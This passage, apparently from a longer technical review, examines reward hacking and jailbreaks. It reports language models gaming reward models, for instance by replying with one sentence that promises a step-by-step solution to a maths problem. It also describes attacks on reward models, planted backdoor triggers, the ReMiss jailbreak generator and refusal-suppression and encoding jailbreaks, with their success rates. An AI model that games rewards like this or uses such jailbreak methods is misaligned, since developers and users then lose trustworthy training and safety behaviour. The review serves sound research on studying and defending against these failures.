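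They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

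Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in training. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. If the peak comes at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 replies, the whole gain is lost at 16, which would take about 24 million replies. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences without sampling so many replies for each prompt, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

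Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not by itself cause the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average, however high the proxy score already is.

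In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy diverged from its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data did raise the gold score, though they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A learner with M comparisons and a KL budget of K can then gain at most

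σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8σ and 300,000 comparisons up to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by 37%. If p is one in a million, even 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of less than 1σ, because so few of the labelled replies have any bearing on the prompt.

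Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without label noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. A developer who keeps collecting the same kind of comparison should expect little improvement from each further batch.

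All of these errors emerged as a by-product of ordinary optimisation. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their laws might not hold for models that could. Later experimenters trained models specifically to attack the reward.

### High benchmark accuracy and large errors

Benchmarks for reward models usually present several replies to one prompt and count how often the preferred reply gets the highest score. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as one asking what RAM stands for and one asking about ROM. When the question is about RAM, a reward model should score the RAM answer above the ROM answer. It should also score the RAM answer higher with the RAM question than with the ROM question.

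People got about 82% of these comparisons right. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA got 53.6% of the first kind and 49.4% of the second, against 50% for guessing. The same models ranked 75.6% of ordinary pairs correctly. A model that only compares replies to the same prompt can apparently do well by recognising good answers in general, without checking closely that they answer the question. The human figure is rough because it comes from three of the researchers judging 100 examples, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The reward models are also small and old by now.

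Newer and larger reward models also fail under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attack model to write replies that the target reward model scored well and a second reward model scored badly. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attack reply to an ordinary one and the judge disagreed. With humans as judges, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% against Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% against Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. All three were among the top performers on RewardBench, a standard public benchmark. An older method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time.

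Each target had a different weakness. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to replies without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. AI judges were a poor substitute for human judges for evaluating these attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter target, human judges put the success rate at 83%, while one AI judge put it at 71% and another at 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the AI judges too.

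These replies were at least partly readable. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their attack model also learns by reinforcement learning, but a fixed scrambling step turns its output into nonsense before the reward model scores it. The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

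| Text scored by the Skywork model | Mean score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random text | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first scrambling method | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second scrambling method | +43.78 | 100% |

The random text is a control, showing that the high scores come from the search and that the reward model does not simply score unfamiliar input highly. Before any optimisation, text from the second scrambling method averaged −18.15. The attack also worked on a Skywork reward model built on Qwen, a different family of language models, where gibberish averaged +16.86 and +14.81, against +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

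The first scrambling method produced high scores only with the whole text. Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish off at various lengths and found that its score stayed below the GPT-5 average up to 1,792 tokens (word fragments). At the full 2,048 tokens, the score jumped from about 7 to above 30. A benchmark of ordinary replies has practically no chance of including such a text, so a reward model can rank first and still contain an error this large.

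A normal training run would probably not find this text either, because it would include the KL penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off for the attacker. Suppose a language model were trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and learned always to write one gibberish text of 2,048 tokens. The 26 points gained over a GPT-5 answer would offset a KL divergence of about 526 from the reference model. The gain would therefore exceed the penalty only if the reference model already gave each token a typical probability above about 77%, which is unlikely for fragments drawn from several languages. The experiment measures how wrong the scores can be, and is weaker evidence about what training will produce.

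### Process reward models

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers also use process reward models, which score each step of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. Step-by-step scores should be harder to exploit because a bad argument can be caught at more points. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on open models from Skywork and Qwen, which score solutions from 0 to 1.

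Tiwari and colleagues began with simple edits. Rewording a solution hardly changed its score, as it should, but the models often missed real faults, such as a false assumption inserted into a step or a solution paired with the wrong question. It is less clear which model misses which fault. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork's model is better at noticing a swapped question, yet in their summary statistics its average drop in score is smaller than Qwen's, 0.20 against 0.32.

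Next they used full access to the reward models' weights to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On competition problems not used in the search, 100 such tokens raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the average from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model fell slightly. Each average covers only eight solutions.

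Finally, they trained a small language model on competition problems using only the process reward. With Skywork's smaller model as the judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This reply earned a high reward because Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution without any mathematics contains no wrong steps.

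The low accuracy is partly due to the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which could hardly solve these problems before training. The large rise in reward without any lasting improvement in the answers is more telling. To find the source of the Skywork reward, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered their scores by only about 0.02, so the rewording itself probably did not cause the drop.

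Qwen's model resisted the token search and then failed completely under training. A developer who tests a reward model against only one kind of attack can therefore miss that it is easy to exploit with another.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to train the reward model on its own mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 successful attack replies, paired each with an ordinary reply marked as better, and retrained the reward model with these pairs added. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the old one. In the experiments with a gold model, peak quality rose only a little, so the main benefit was that training became less likely to go wrong.

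Ordinary accuracy, measured by the overall RewardBench score, rose slightly from 83.29% to 83.99%. Scores improved on difficult conversations but fell slightly on easy ones (97.2% to 96.1%) and on safety (85.4% to 85.1%). Computing time tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the resulting language models worse, perhaps because the examples are too alike.

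A repaired model may only have learned to recognise the attack it trained on. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, examined this in reward models and in models that rank search results. They started with 100 prompts on which every reward model tested ranked the replies correctly, then edited the rejected replies until one outscored the preferred reply or they reached the limit of 512 editing steps. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into good replies and counted any rise in score as a failure.

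| Attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model | Success before repair | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's weights | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant sentences inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack protected unevenly against the others, and training against four kinds together generally worked best. Even then, plausible word swaps almost always succeeded eventually, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues point out that smaller attack budgets make success rates look misleadingly low. The combined training reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9% on average across two benchmarks.

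They then used larger versions of these reward models to train 8-billion-parameter language models. With the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred the model trained on the repaired reward in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward in 39.9%. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and they rest on an AI judge's verdicts. The repaired reward also kept the language models closer to the reference model, as one would expect if it had fewer errors that training could exploit.

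Shen and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar benefit by training a reward model on contrasting prompts. Human raters preferred replies from the language model trained with it in 42.2% of cases and replies from the standard one in 31.1%. The replies became more useful but barely more factual. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, so the usual benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

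Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and makes training less sensitive to errors in its scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily each sign could flip.

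A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features of the text. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the reply's features from the group average)

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. If a reply has an advantage of 0.5 and its features lie at a distance of 2 from the average, Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the reply keeps 60% of its influence on training. A reply with Δ = 0.05 gets a factor of −1, which reverses its effect on training, as if its advantage had the wrong sign.

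The gains were largest where the reward model was weakest. In a summarising task with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the gold judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time after training with the new method, compared with 21% after ordinary training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on general instructions, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the new method raised it to 48.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on summaries, however, the new method reached only 66.0%, against 66.9% for ordinary training and 78.3% for a competing method.

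This repair leaves the reward model unchanged, so its benchmark accuracy stays the same, and it adds almost no running time. It still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very small, the true reward collapsed under the new method too. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the gold judge's verdicts, which a developer who has only the imperfect reward cannot do.

### The missing test against jailbreaks

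Together, these experiments give strong evidence that a reward model can score well on benchmarks and still make very large errors, and reasonable evidence that more robust reward models reduce reward hacking. None of the studies measures whether a language model trained on a more robust reward is also harder for users to jailbreak. The studies that trained language models on a repaired reward tested them on everyday work such as summaries, technical questions and general instructions.

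The repairs mostly teach the reward model that nonsense and clumsy edits are worse than ordinary replies, which has little to do with whether refusing is better than complying. Bukharin and colleagues' retrained model was no more accurate on safety comparisons than before. A repair could still help if it corrected a reward model that scores a harmful reply above a refusal because of the reply's style or length, since training would then push towards the refusal.

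A more robust reward could have a small harmful side effect. Tamber and colleagues' language models stayed closer to the reference model, which can make refusals rarer, as raising β did in the forgery example. Their measurements cover training as a whole, so they do not show whether this happens on harmful prompts.

After release, an attacker also interacts only with the language model, not with the reward model that shaped its habits. During training, by contrast, the language model is directly exposed to the reward model's errors because every reply gets a score. A fair test of a repaired reward model would train two language models identically except for the reward, then give the same adaptive attacker the same number of attempts against each. It would also need to separate the effect of the repair from that of adversarial training, which adds hostile prompts to the language model's training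 and could improve refusals even if the reward stayed the same.

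## Experiments that infer a reward from the safety-trained model

Outsiders can rarely examine the reward model used to train a language model, so Xie and colleagues (ICLR 2025) infer a reward from the finished model. They use this inferred reward to support their claim that jailbreaks exploit a misspecified reward.

### The implicit reward and ReGap

The inference uses the same rearrangement of the exact solution as DPO:

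log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The left-hand side is the implicit reward. It is positive for replies that training made more likely and negative for replies that training made less likely. As in DPO, the log Z(x) term cancels in the difference between two replies to the same prompt. Xie and colleagues call that difference ReGap, short for reward gap. For a harmless reply y⁺ and a harmful reply y⁻,

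ReGap = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

If training reached the exact solution, ReGap equals the difference in reward between the two replies, divided by β. A negative value would then mean the reward ranked them in the wrong order.

Because real training stops short of that solution, ReGap on a real model measures only how much training changed the odds between two replies, whatever caused the change. Xie and colleagues note that the calculation works for any model fine-tuned from the reference model. This includes models that never had a reward, such as Vicuna, one of the models they attacked, which was trained only on example conversations. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, uses "misspecification" for a fault in the score used in training, whether it came from human labels, AI labels or an automatic checker. A negative ReGap points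 to such a fault only if there was a score and training followed it.

### Wrong rankings and insufficient corrections

The table shows three made-up cases. Each gives the probabilities of one refusal and one harmful reply before and after safety training. Other replies account for the remaining probability.

| Case | Refusal | Harmful reply | ReGap | Likelier after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
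| Successful training | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.01 | +3.8 | Refusal |
| Wrong ranking | 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −1.1 | Harmful reply |
| Insufficient correction | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.5 | +1.6 | Harmful reply |

When training succeeds, the refusal becomes nine times as likely and the harmful reply one-fifth as likely, so ReGap is log 9 + log 5, or 3.8. In the wrong-ranking case, the refusal becomes less likely and the harmful reply more likely. In the insufficient-correction case, both probabilities move in the right direction, but the harmful reply was 12 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model. Training reduced that ratio only to 2.5, so the model still usually complies.

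Rearranging the definition of ReGap shows how far training has to go:

log odds of refusal after training = log odds of refusal before training + ReGap

The refusal becomes more likely than the harmful reply only if ReGap exceeds the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the harmful reply. In the last row, that threshold is log 12, or about 2.5, so a ReGap of 1.6 is too small.

A negative ReGap does not guarantee a jailbreak either. If training lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of a harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.05, ReGap is −1.7, but the refusal is still 16 times as likely as the harmful reply. A ReGap near zero means that training hardly changed the odds between the two replies, as expected for a prompt unlike anything in the training data. Xie and colleagues take values "close to or below 0" as signs of misspecification, so their definition covers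 both prompts where training shifted the odds toward the harmful reply and prompts where it had little effect on them.

If the reward ranks the replies wrongly, the developer has to correct the reward, because more training on it makes the model worse. If the reward ranks them correctly but training changed the model too little, the same labels may be enough with longer training or a lower β. Wolf and colleagues' Behaviour Expectation Bounds also address this second problem.

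#### How often training fails to reverse a ranking

Insufficient correction seems common on ordinary preference data. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish the implicit reward's ranking from the ranking based on the trained model's own probabilities. They consider the ranking based on probabilities more important in practice because the model's replies come from those probabilities.

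They prove that DPO reverses a wrong ranking only once the loss on that pair falls to log(1 + exp(−βc)), where c is the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the worse reply. With β = 0.1 and odds of 12 to 1, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.58. But the odds between two long replies can be far more extreme, because small differences accumulate over hundreds of words. If c is 50, with the same β, the loss has to fall below 0.007.

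Chen and colleagues then trained three small models with DPO on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. At its lowest loss on held-out data, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings it initially got wrong. Training mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

The exact solution would do much better. If 60% of people prefer the better reply and β is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of that reply by 1.5¹⁰, about 58, which is enough to reverse odds of 12 to 1 against it. On one preference dataset, Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model gave the preferred reply the higher probability in only 40% of pairs. Chen and colleagues calculated that the exact solution would have achieved 99% at the median of the β values they tried.

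These pairs came from general instructions. The preferred replies tend to be long, which lowers their probability, whereas refusals are usually short. After adjusting for length, Chen and colleagues put Llama 2's ranking accuracy at 53%, against 97% for exact training. The result shows that training often leaves wrong rankings in place, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on harmful requests.

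A model's implicit reward can rank replies almost perfectly even if the model never produces a good one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network. The preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start, and the rejected route did not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the model could not generate a single correct route. They prove that training can rank correct replies above incorrect ones by a margin δ without multiplying the total probability of correct replies by more than exp(δ/β), so correct replies that start out extremely unlikely can remain so.

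### The planted-backdoor test

To check that ReGap detects misspecification, Xie and colleagues used models with a known fault. Other researchers had poisoned the preference data of five models built on Llama 2 7B so that each would comply with harmful requests when a secret string, the trigger, appeared at the end of the prompt. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues treated the model's reply without the trigger as harmless and its reply with the trigger as harmful, then measured how often ReGap was negative.

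| Text added to the prompt | Share of prompts with a negative ReGap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 20% |
| Triggers belonging to the other models | About 40% |
| The model's own trigger | Nearly 99% |

The true trigger stands out clearly when its effect is averaged over many prompts. A single negative value is much weaker evidence, since a string with no planted meaning for the model also produced one on 40% of prompts. In one of the five models, some of the other models' triggers produced negative values on more than 50% of prompts.

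The triggered model produced the harmful replies itself, so it was bound to give them fairly high probability under the same conditions, which makes the near-99% figure less impressive. The tester also has to know the trigger in advance to obtain those replies, so the experiment does not show that ReGap could find an unknown backdoor.

The backdoor experiment is useful mainly because the cause is known. The poisoned labels favoured harmful replies when the trigger was present, and ReGap became negative there, as the theory predicts. For ordinary jailbreaks, however, Xie and colleagues have to infer in the other direction, from a low ReGap to a faulty reward. Their description of jailbreaks as naturally occurring backdoors assumes that the two have the same kind of cause.

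Later detectors find triggers without using a reward. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and looks for inputs that use those changes unusually. The method flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It was also nearly perfect on five models poisoned through reinforcement learning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares internal activations. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the trigger were far beyond the threshold for the most unusual 5%. A developer searching for unknown backdoors would do better with methods like these because they don't require a harmful reply for comparison.

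### Successful and failed attacks

Xie and colleagues next used ReGap to attack models with no planted backdoor. They optimised over inputs to train ReMiss, a generator of text that lowers ReGap when added to a harmful request. Their main test used 104 requests held out from AdvBench, a public list of 520. The target models all date from 2023 or 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

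| Target model | Requests that succeeded on the first attempt | Requests that succeeded within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.5% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 49.0% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 48.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The most informative comparison is with AdvPrompter, an earlier generator that uses nearly the same optimisation procedure but aims only to make a chosen harmful reply likely. Within ten attempts, AdvPrompter succeeded on 67.5% of requests against Vicuna 13B, compared with 94.2% for ReMiss. On Llama 2 the figures were 7.7% and 10.6%, a difference of three requests in a single training run. A third attack, AutoDAN, succeeded on 63.2% of first attempts against Vicuna 7B, a higher rate than ReMiss.

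Prompts developed against Vicuna 7B also worked on closed models. They succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 within ten attempts, and on 22.1% of requests to GPT-4 at the first attempt, compared with 3.1% for AdvPrompter's prompts.

#### Why ReGap predicts success

Xie and colleagues also tested how well ReGap separates successful attacks on Vicuna 13B from failed ones. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower ReGap than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. ReGap scored 0.97, while the older measure, the probability of a chosen harmful reply, scored 0.82. Almost every prompt with a negative ReGap was a successful jailbreak.

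Much of this correlation follows from how ReGap and attack success are defined. ReGap equals the log odds of refusal under the trained model minus the log odds under the reference model, and the first term largely determines whether the model refuses. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase such as "Sorry", so their test of success was close to a test of refusal. One would therefore expect a high AUROC even if the training reward had been perfect and training had simply been too weak.

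The comparison with the older measure also doesn't isolate the reward's contribution, because the older measure leaves out both the probability of the refusal and the reference model. The improvement from 0.82 to 0.97 might come entirely from including the refusal's probability, in which case the trained model's odds alone would predict success just as well.

When Xie and colleagues removed the reference model from the search, their success rate against Llama 2 fell from 10.6% to zero. They attribute the drop to the search over-optimising for a low probability of refusal. This is a reason to keep the reference model as a stabiliser, but it doesn't show that the search was finding errors in Llama 2's training reward. The search also gave the trained model's probabilities many times the weight of the reference model's, so it minimised something closer to the plain odds of refusal than to ReGap.

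#### Positive gaps on Llama 2

On most target models, ReGap was clearly positive for the original requests. After the attack it fell to around zero and was negative for nearly half of them. A value around zero suggests that training had little influence on these prompts. Missing coverage would explain that at least as well as a reward that was higher for the harmful reply.

On Llama 2, ReGap stayed positive for every request even with the attack text added. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's robustness, and Llama 2 was the hardest of the five models to attack. But attacks succeeded within ten attempts on 11 of the 104 requests, and on 37.2% of those in HarmBench, a different list of harmful requests. Successes despite positive gaps look like insufficient corrections, and the claim that jailbreaks occur where the reward is misspecified does not explain them. Llama 2 may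 instead have given a harmful reply different from the one used to compute ReGap.

### The choice of reference model and replies

ReGap should use the exact model that safety training started from, but developers rarely publish it. Xie and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the reference for every target, including Mistral 7B, which a different company trained from scratch. With a target like Mistral, ReGap mixes the effects of safety training with every other difference between the two models. They also attacked Llama 2 using TinyLlama, a much smaller model, as the reference. The attack failed on every request at the first attempt but still succeeded on 10.6% within ten. They conclude that the reference doesn't have to match the target so closely. This makes the attack more practical, but a mismatched reference cannot recover the training reward, so the result weakens the case that the attack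 works by recovering it.

*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety across languages, found that the choice greatly affects measurement. The researchers translated 100 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, into five languages. They calculated the same gap as ReGap, using the published base model as the reference, and a simpler gap from the trained model alone, which is the difference in average log probability per token.

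| Model and language | Attack success rate | Gap relative to the base model | Per-token gap, trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 9% | 27.0 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 57% | 29.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5, English | 13% | 13.8 | 1.87 |
| Qwen 2.5, Swahili | 98% | 23.8 | 0.20 |

The ReGap-style gap, measured relative to the base model, was larger in Swahili than in English, although both models were far less safe in Swahili. The simpler gap followed the success rates much more closely. On a third model, Gemma 2, the ReGap-style gap was more consistent with the success rates. It was 214.6 in English, where no request succeeded, and 96.6 in Swahili, where 26% did.

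Zhao and colleagues blame the unsuitable reference model and the length of the replies, among other things. A reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so if training lowers each token's by 0.1, a harmful reply of 200 tokens contributes 20 to the gap and one of 20 tokens contributes 2. A large positive gap can therefore reflect a long harmful reply more than effective training. The total also doesn't show where in the reply the change occurred, which matters if safety training mainly affects the first few words.

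Zhao and colleagues changed the reference and the treatment of length at once, so their results do not show which change caused the problem. They also count irrelevant replies as successful attacks, which probably inflates the rates in languages the models handle badly. Even so, ReGap was positive alongside a 98% attack success rate, which is hard to reconcile with using its sign as a safety test.

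#### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward can depend on the exact words of a reply. They trained small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, using four handwritten versions of each. The implicit rewards ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, accuracy fell to about 2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary reward models trained on the same data ranked all the paraphrases correctly.

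They trace this to how a language model assigns probability. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the words that could replace it, including synonyms. Training on one refusal can therefore make a differently worded refusal less likely. A ReGap computed from the second refusal could then be negative even though the labels favoured refusing. The effect was much weaker in tests on larger and more varied datasets. In those tests, implicit rewards did somewhat worse than ordinary ones on paraphrased or translated replies, and about as well or better on new subjects.

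Comparing only two chosen replies may also miss changes in the probability of others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO runs meant only to teach models to refuse. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected reply were refusals. The training loss fell, so the implicit reward increasingly favoured the preferred replies. But probability shifted from refusals to other kinds of reply, and the refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The gap between two replies can therefore grow while a model becomes much less safe, although the refusal pairs do not give a ReGap in Xie and colleagues' sense because they compared one refusal with another.

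### Checking an inferred reward against a known one

An inferred reward is easier to trust if it matches the real one in cases where researchers know both. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) created such cases by training two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. Then, without the classifier, they fitted a new reward for each model that scored the trained model's replies above the original model's. The fitted rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, the latter slightly better than the classifier.

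Joselowitz and colleagues warn that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A researcher who has only a sample of replies cannot tell whether a model avoids insults because its reward penalised toxicity or because it penalised a list of rude words. ReGap removes this ambiguity for a given pair of replies by using exact probabilities, but this assumes that training reached the exact solution with the right reference model.

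Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. They start with equal weight on every feature of the text and narrow the range over five rounds of data. When they used the reward from the first round to train a new model, the model learned to avoid toxicity by producing repetitive, broken-off text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. An inferred reward can therefore match much of a model's behaviour and still poorly describe what its developer rewarded.

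The range of plausible rewards was widest for texts unlike those in the data, and uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the data. This is partly due to the method, since uncertainty about the weights of a linear reward matters more when a text's features are extreme. It is still a useful warning for jailbreak research, because attackers favour unusual inputs.

Bou et al. and Joselowitz et al. both fit rewards that depend only on the reply. Such a reward gives forgery instructions the same score after a plain request as after a long piece of fiction, so it cannot be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Their experiments support the general idea of recovering a reward from behaviour, but do not test Xie et al.'s more specific claim about jailbreak prompts.

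## Experiments on what safety training changes in a model

Researchers have also looked for causes of jailbreaks outside the reward: the other goals a model learns, the range of inputs that safety training covers, the parts of a reply that safety training changes, and later training that weakens its effects. Each of these would produce some results that a faulty reward would not, although several can affect the same model.

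### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt that the model cannot refuse without disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because initial training covers far more varied text than safety training. The model therefore acquires abilities, such as reading encoded text, that work on inputs where it never learned to refuse.

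Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all now historical models, with only the access an ordinary chat user has. Their main set of 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Without any attack, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to these requests 3% of the time, and Claude never did.

The researchers tested competing objectives by adding instructions that ruled out the usual ways of refusing. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of the requests and Claude with 16%. When the researchers reversed the instructions, neither model complied with any request, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. Another attack asked the model to begin its reply with particular words. It worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the requested opening was a neutral greeting, a difference of only five requests. It never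 worked on Claude.

The main test of mismatched generalisation put both the request and the reply in a common text encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify.

But unfamiliar input was only part of the explanation. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4, and encoding only the reply worked on 6%. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, which would explain why encoding both worked so much better.

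Attacks that combined techniques worked best. The strongest succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude, with similar results on 317 other requests that the researchers had not used to design the attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Training against a particular attack could still help. A role-play attack that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 failed on all of those to Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way.

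*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in safety training than each attack alone.

#### How these explanations differ from a faulty reward

Competing objectives can undermine safety training even when the reward ranks replies correctly, because an added instruction can have the same effect as the reworded forgery request in the earlier toy case. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict partly to the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training. The competing-objectives account therefore predicts successful attacks on prompts where the reward still favours refusing, which the faulty-reward account does not.

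The conflict can also be within the reward itself, as when InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness even on harmful requests. In such cases, both accounts describe the same failure. Wei and colleagues did not have the reward models' scores, so their experiments show that attacks designed around their two principles work, but give only indirect evidence about what happened in training.

Mismatched generalisation predicts that a model becomes vulnerable in new ways as it gains abilities, even if the reward stays the same. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fits this prediction, although the two models differed in many other respects. To fix the problem, developers would need to train on requests in the new form rather than correct labels. A faulty reward could still undermine this fix. A reward model that cannot decode encoded requests does no harm while the training data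 contains none, but its scores would be unreliable once developers added some.

Wei and colleagues argued that neither more data nor larger models alone would solve these problems, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They were judging the methods of 2023, so their argument applies less directly to a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose training already includes hostile prompts.

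### Shallow safety training

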